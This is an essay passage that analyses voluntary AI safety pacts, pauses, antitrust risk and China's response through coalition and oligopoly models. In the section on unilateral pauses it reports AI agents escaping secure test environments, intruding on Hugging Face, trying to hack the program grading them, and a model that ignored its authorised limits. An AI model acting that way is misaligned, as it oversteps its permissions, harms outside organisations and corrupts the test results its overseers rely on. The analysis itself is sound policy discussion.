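The first companies to make the White House commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, their pledge covered only future models more capable than any then available, so it didn't affect anything they were already selling. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that they didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that the companies may already have been following most of the guidelines. Where they were, the pledge had no depth, because it didn't require them to change what they did.

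Less than two months later, the White House (2023) announced eight more signatories. A pact that can double its membership so quickly probably requires little of its members. Four of the original seven took on slightly more by founding the Frontier Model Forum, which Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* describes as a body for safety research, best practices and sharing information.

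On paper, the Seoul commitments were much deeper. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying the companies had committed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks. Keeping that promise could mean giving up an entire model, and the promise applies whatever rivals do.

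However, each company measures the risks by its own published method and decides for itself when it has reduced them enough. A careful company and a careless one could both keep the promise while releasing equally dangerous models. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published its method, but not whether it would ever hold a model back, because a company that has never held one back may have reduced every risk or set its threshold very high.

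### Five months in 2026

According to The Decoder, the signatories of the July 2026 letter included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry were worried, but it reveals little about what their employers would give up.

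The employers responded on Saturday, September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed working through.

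*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Four leaders endorsed a slower pace, but none specified a rate of progress.

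Evaluators could still matter a good deal. In the five-team race examined earlier, a full pact can hold if members notice a departure in time to respond, but fails if a team can leave in secret. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. A speed limit might therefore work only among companies that admit evaluators.

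The White House Accord followed seventeen days later. The five largest users of computing power all signed it, as did Nvidia, their most important chip supplier, so by that count it's a grand coalition. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of precautions that the signatories accepted: monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, checking internally that this monitoring works, having an independent outsider assess it, and reporting the results to a board committee.

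The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, specifies no single way of testing. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words in the document and found "should" throughout and no deadlines. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* concluded that the commitments don't appear to go much further than frontier developers' earlier promises. Nvidia could have created a penalty for leaving by promising to withhold chips from any company that broke its word, but the Accord contains no such provision.

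The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump called it "morally binding".

The government had been a reluctant partner until then. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an executive order on voluntary reviews because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version of the order in June. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, considers the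 Accord's support for outside evaluators a real change because officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have tied their precautions to what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

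A clause like this can hold a pact together. In the testing example from the section on oligopoly theory, a pact of all five companies fails when each company's tests are worth 6 points to every company. The other four would carry on without the fifth, so it gets 168 points by leaving and 120 by staying. But if the four have published a rule that they stop testing when any rival does, and the fifth believes them, it expects only 100 points from leaving, so it stays.

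This works only if the companies would follow the rule when the time came. OpenAI's provision is optional, so the company can decide afterwards whether to use it. A rival that expects OpenAI to keep its safeguards anyway has no reason to be deterred.

The same provision can serve as an exit. It applies to any competitor, including one that never joined a pact. If each rival has a 5% chance in a given year of releasing a system that triggers the clause, the chance that at least one does is about 19% with four rivals and about 34% with eight. If all the members had such clauses, one outsider's release could excuse them all. An open-weight release would be especially awkward because its developer couldn't undo it by withdrawing the model.

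Anthropic's condition depends on its position in the race. On the ECI, it was level with OpenAI in June 2026, and the typical top model since GPT-4 has kept its lead for only about seven weeks. If a significant lead means more than that, Anthropic would seldom have one. The change releases the company from its promise when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest in race models.

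Anthropic makes a serious argument that a company that pauses alone mostly changes who is in front, and may hand the lead to a less careful one. It therefore said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) quotes and examines this offer.

Such an offer resembles the membership thresholds in the section on coalition theory, and it suits an assurance game, where everyone would stop if they could rely on the rest to do the same. But several developers could make the same offer and all keep waiting for each other. Anthropic pointed out that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

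### Pauses that companies took alone

In 2026 several companies took costly precautions by themselves, which no company does in the simplest free-riding model. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September OpenAI paused training a second time because agents had again escaped a secure test environment, according to Fortune. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

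These decisions are easier to explain if precautions also bring a company benefits that it doesn't share. The most obvious is security, because an agent that escapes its test environment threatens the company's own systems. Amodei's essay also describes how the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the program that graded them, and a developer that can't trust its test results doesn't know what it is selling. A model that ignores the limits its users set is also a poor product.

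Legal liability is another possible motive, because the agents intruded on real organisations that could sue. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, disclosed an investigation that had been under way for weeks. AI Central reported that the FTC planned to compel testimony from executives.

Companies also had their reputations to protect. Eastland cited a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although Basu noted that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

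OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own agents, which suggests that security and liability motivated them more than concern for the public. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks began. If concern for everyone's safety had been enough, those warnings might have led to a pause. These episodes are therefore compatible with free riding. They show that some of the benefit of caution goes to the careful company, especially after an accident.

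Such private benefits can reduce what a pact achieves. In the linear game with five companies and b = 0.4, the stable pact has three members and the group gains 3. If testing also brings each tester a private benefit of 0.3, a pact of two is enough to make testing worthwhile for its members, so the third leaves and the group's gain falls to 2.6. Once the private benefit reaches 0.6, however, every company tests without a pact and the group gains 8. Moderate pressure from courts and customers could therefore shrink a pact, though strong pressure would make it unnecessary.

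Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another private benefit, recruitment. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "a cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence. There is little evidence for the effect apart from Amodei's account, and practices that demand little of a company are surely easier to spread this way than long delays.

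### Antitrust law

A company can legally pause on its own, but it may break the law if it agrees with its competitors to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, which means they condemn it without considering its justification. A coordinated pause looks much like such an agreement, because rivals would be promising one another to hold back new models.

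Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop developing similar models. The developers resume work once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement. If they all sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might well call it illegal per se. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for leaving make a pause work, but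 also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Having few developers makes this worse. In Selten's market with five companies, the price rises by a sixth of the added unit cost if one company tests, and by five sixths if all five do. When one company becomes slower or more expensive, its customers can switch to another, but a pact that covers nearly the whole market leaves them few alternatives. A court that weighs harms against benefits would therefore examine a pact among five dominant companies more closely than one among five small ones. In a per se case, a larger joint share doesn't change the rule, but it increases the number of customers who can sue, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

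Safety might not be an accepted defence either. The Supreme Court once rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety argument about AI, since its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't parties to any transaction. But even a company that expected to win would have to consider years of litigation.

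On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cited the July letter as evidence that coordination had begun. The employees who signed it had given "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development as a reason to coordinate.

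The public statements look like weak evidence of an agreement, because they contain no speed, no date and no consequence for going faster. The plaintiffs may find more evidence in the companies' private messages. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported that they also accept companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI will escape human control, but he doesn't want private agreements between rivals to govern its safety.

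The two leading developers disagree about whether they need the government's permission. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both positions are reasonable for the step each was discussing. Anthropic and OpenAI can each admit evaluators without an agreement, but they can't set a common speed limit without one.

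The Accord might give them some protection. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this could be the most important part of the document if it works as the waiver Amodei sought. But it seems doubtful that the promise would protect an agreement to pause. The Accord has no legal force, and a federal decision not to prosecute wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private customers. The promise also covers standards and practices, not product delays. Developers probably take less legal risk in discussing how to test their models than in discussing when to release them.

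Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Such a law would also bind companies that never wanted a pact, unlike the voluntary agreements in coalition theory.

### Whether the campaign protects incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules mainly to keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could bear the burdens Amodei proposes, and that open-source developers may be the real target. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be. The evaluation group METR, for instance, gets part of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The New Indian Express cites George Stigler, the economist who also described why firms prefer to stay outside a cartel. He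 argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires the regulation that governs it.

AI Central makes a more specific charge about the Accord. The signatories said the four layers might later become law. If they did, the signatories would have written rules that they could meet immediately, with staff and committees they already have, but that their smaller competitors could not. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the safety campaign as a strategy for locking out competitors. That makes the Accord look even weaker as protection against an antitrust case.

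Amodei has an answer to the accusation that Anthropic is trying to lock in its dominance. He replies that the rules should spare small companies, and according to Lawfare, he has repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for companies not working at the frontier. Anthropic had faced the accusation before his September essay. When he asked for mandatory government testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would make it.

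The cost of compliance matters less for frontier developers than for smaller ones. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, about 0.2% of what Anthropic raised in the first nine months of 2026. A company that can afford to train a frontier model could afford this too, but many smaller developers could not. Exempting companies below the frontier would answer much of the objection about cost.

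It wouldn't answer the complaint that a speed limit favours whoever leads when the limit begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race to the bottom is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the current race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause would keep Anthropic ahead while it sold them.

If the critics are right about the motive, a pact might last longer than the free-riding model predicts. Members of price cartels repair their agreements because they profit from them, and an AI pact that kept competitors out would give its members a similar reason to repair it. But they would have less reason to enforce the parts that slowed their own work, so the pact could last while doing little for safety.

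On the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would prove they wanted regulatory capture. A refusal would not prove this, because a sincere company that feared losing its customers would also refuse. That fear is why its employees and executives ask for a collective arrangement.

### Meta and China

Meta wasn't part of the September exchange. Three days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Yet he signed the Accord two weeks later and called it a starting point for industry standards.

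As the paradox would predict, Meta joined the pact that constrained it little and stayed out of the one that might have constrained it a lot. It had only recently caught up with the leaders, so a speed limit would have held it back just as its investment was beginning to pay off. Zuckerberg may also believe that each company can judge for itself when to delay, and Meta's decision on Muse gives that view some support.

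China's reaction was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives", according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Insider. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan part of a Cold War playbook intended to hold back Chinese AI. In an article published the same weekend, China's minister of state security complained about countries that restrict others' access to advanced technology. China Daily described a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

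The complaint has some merit. Amodei wants China to accept limits eventually, but he also wants tighter controls on the chips it can buy and on its copying of American models. In Stafford and Trager's model, a lagging country agrees to stop because the leader shares technology with it. Amodei's plan would withhold technology and offer China little in return for accepting limits except a lower risk of disaster. Chinese officials might still value that if they came to share his view of the danger.

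Their refusal limits what American companies can do together. Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies can't exceed their lead over China, because Chinese projects that didn't pace themselves would pull ahead. So even if a pact covered every American frontier developer, companies outside it could still determine its depth. Chinese developers will sometimes join an international pledge, as Zhipu AI did in Seoul, though that one required little of its members.

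Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, his government did agree with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might stop an accident from becoming a confrontation, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

### Broad and shallow, or an early stage

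So far the pacts fit the paradox well. The Accord includes all five of the largest users of computing power and adds little to what they were already doing. The commitment to embedded evaluators was deeper, and on 12 September only two companies made it. The linear game also predicts two members when a contribution is worth 0.6 to each company. But that match may be a coincidence, because stable pacts in the game depend on each member believing that the others would stop if it left, and Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for OpenAI.

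In 2023 the companies promised outside oversight without naming anyone to provide it, but by November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay Amodei asked for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. The Accord's reference to future laws leaves room for one like this, although Trump could equally cite the Accord to argue that no law is needed.

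Between the Seoul commitments and the Accord, the companies accepted more inspection, but Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Inspection is less of a burden on a company than pausing. It could still be the necessary first stage, since competitors are unlikely to slow down together until each can check on the others.

A clearer sign of depth would be several developers holding back finished models at the same time under an agreement, when each could have made money by releasing its own. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't meet that standard, because the company had its own reasons not to sell a model that ignored its limits.
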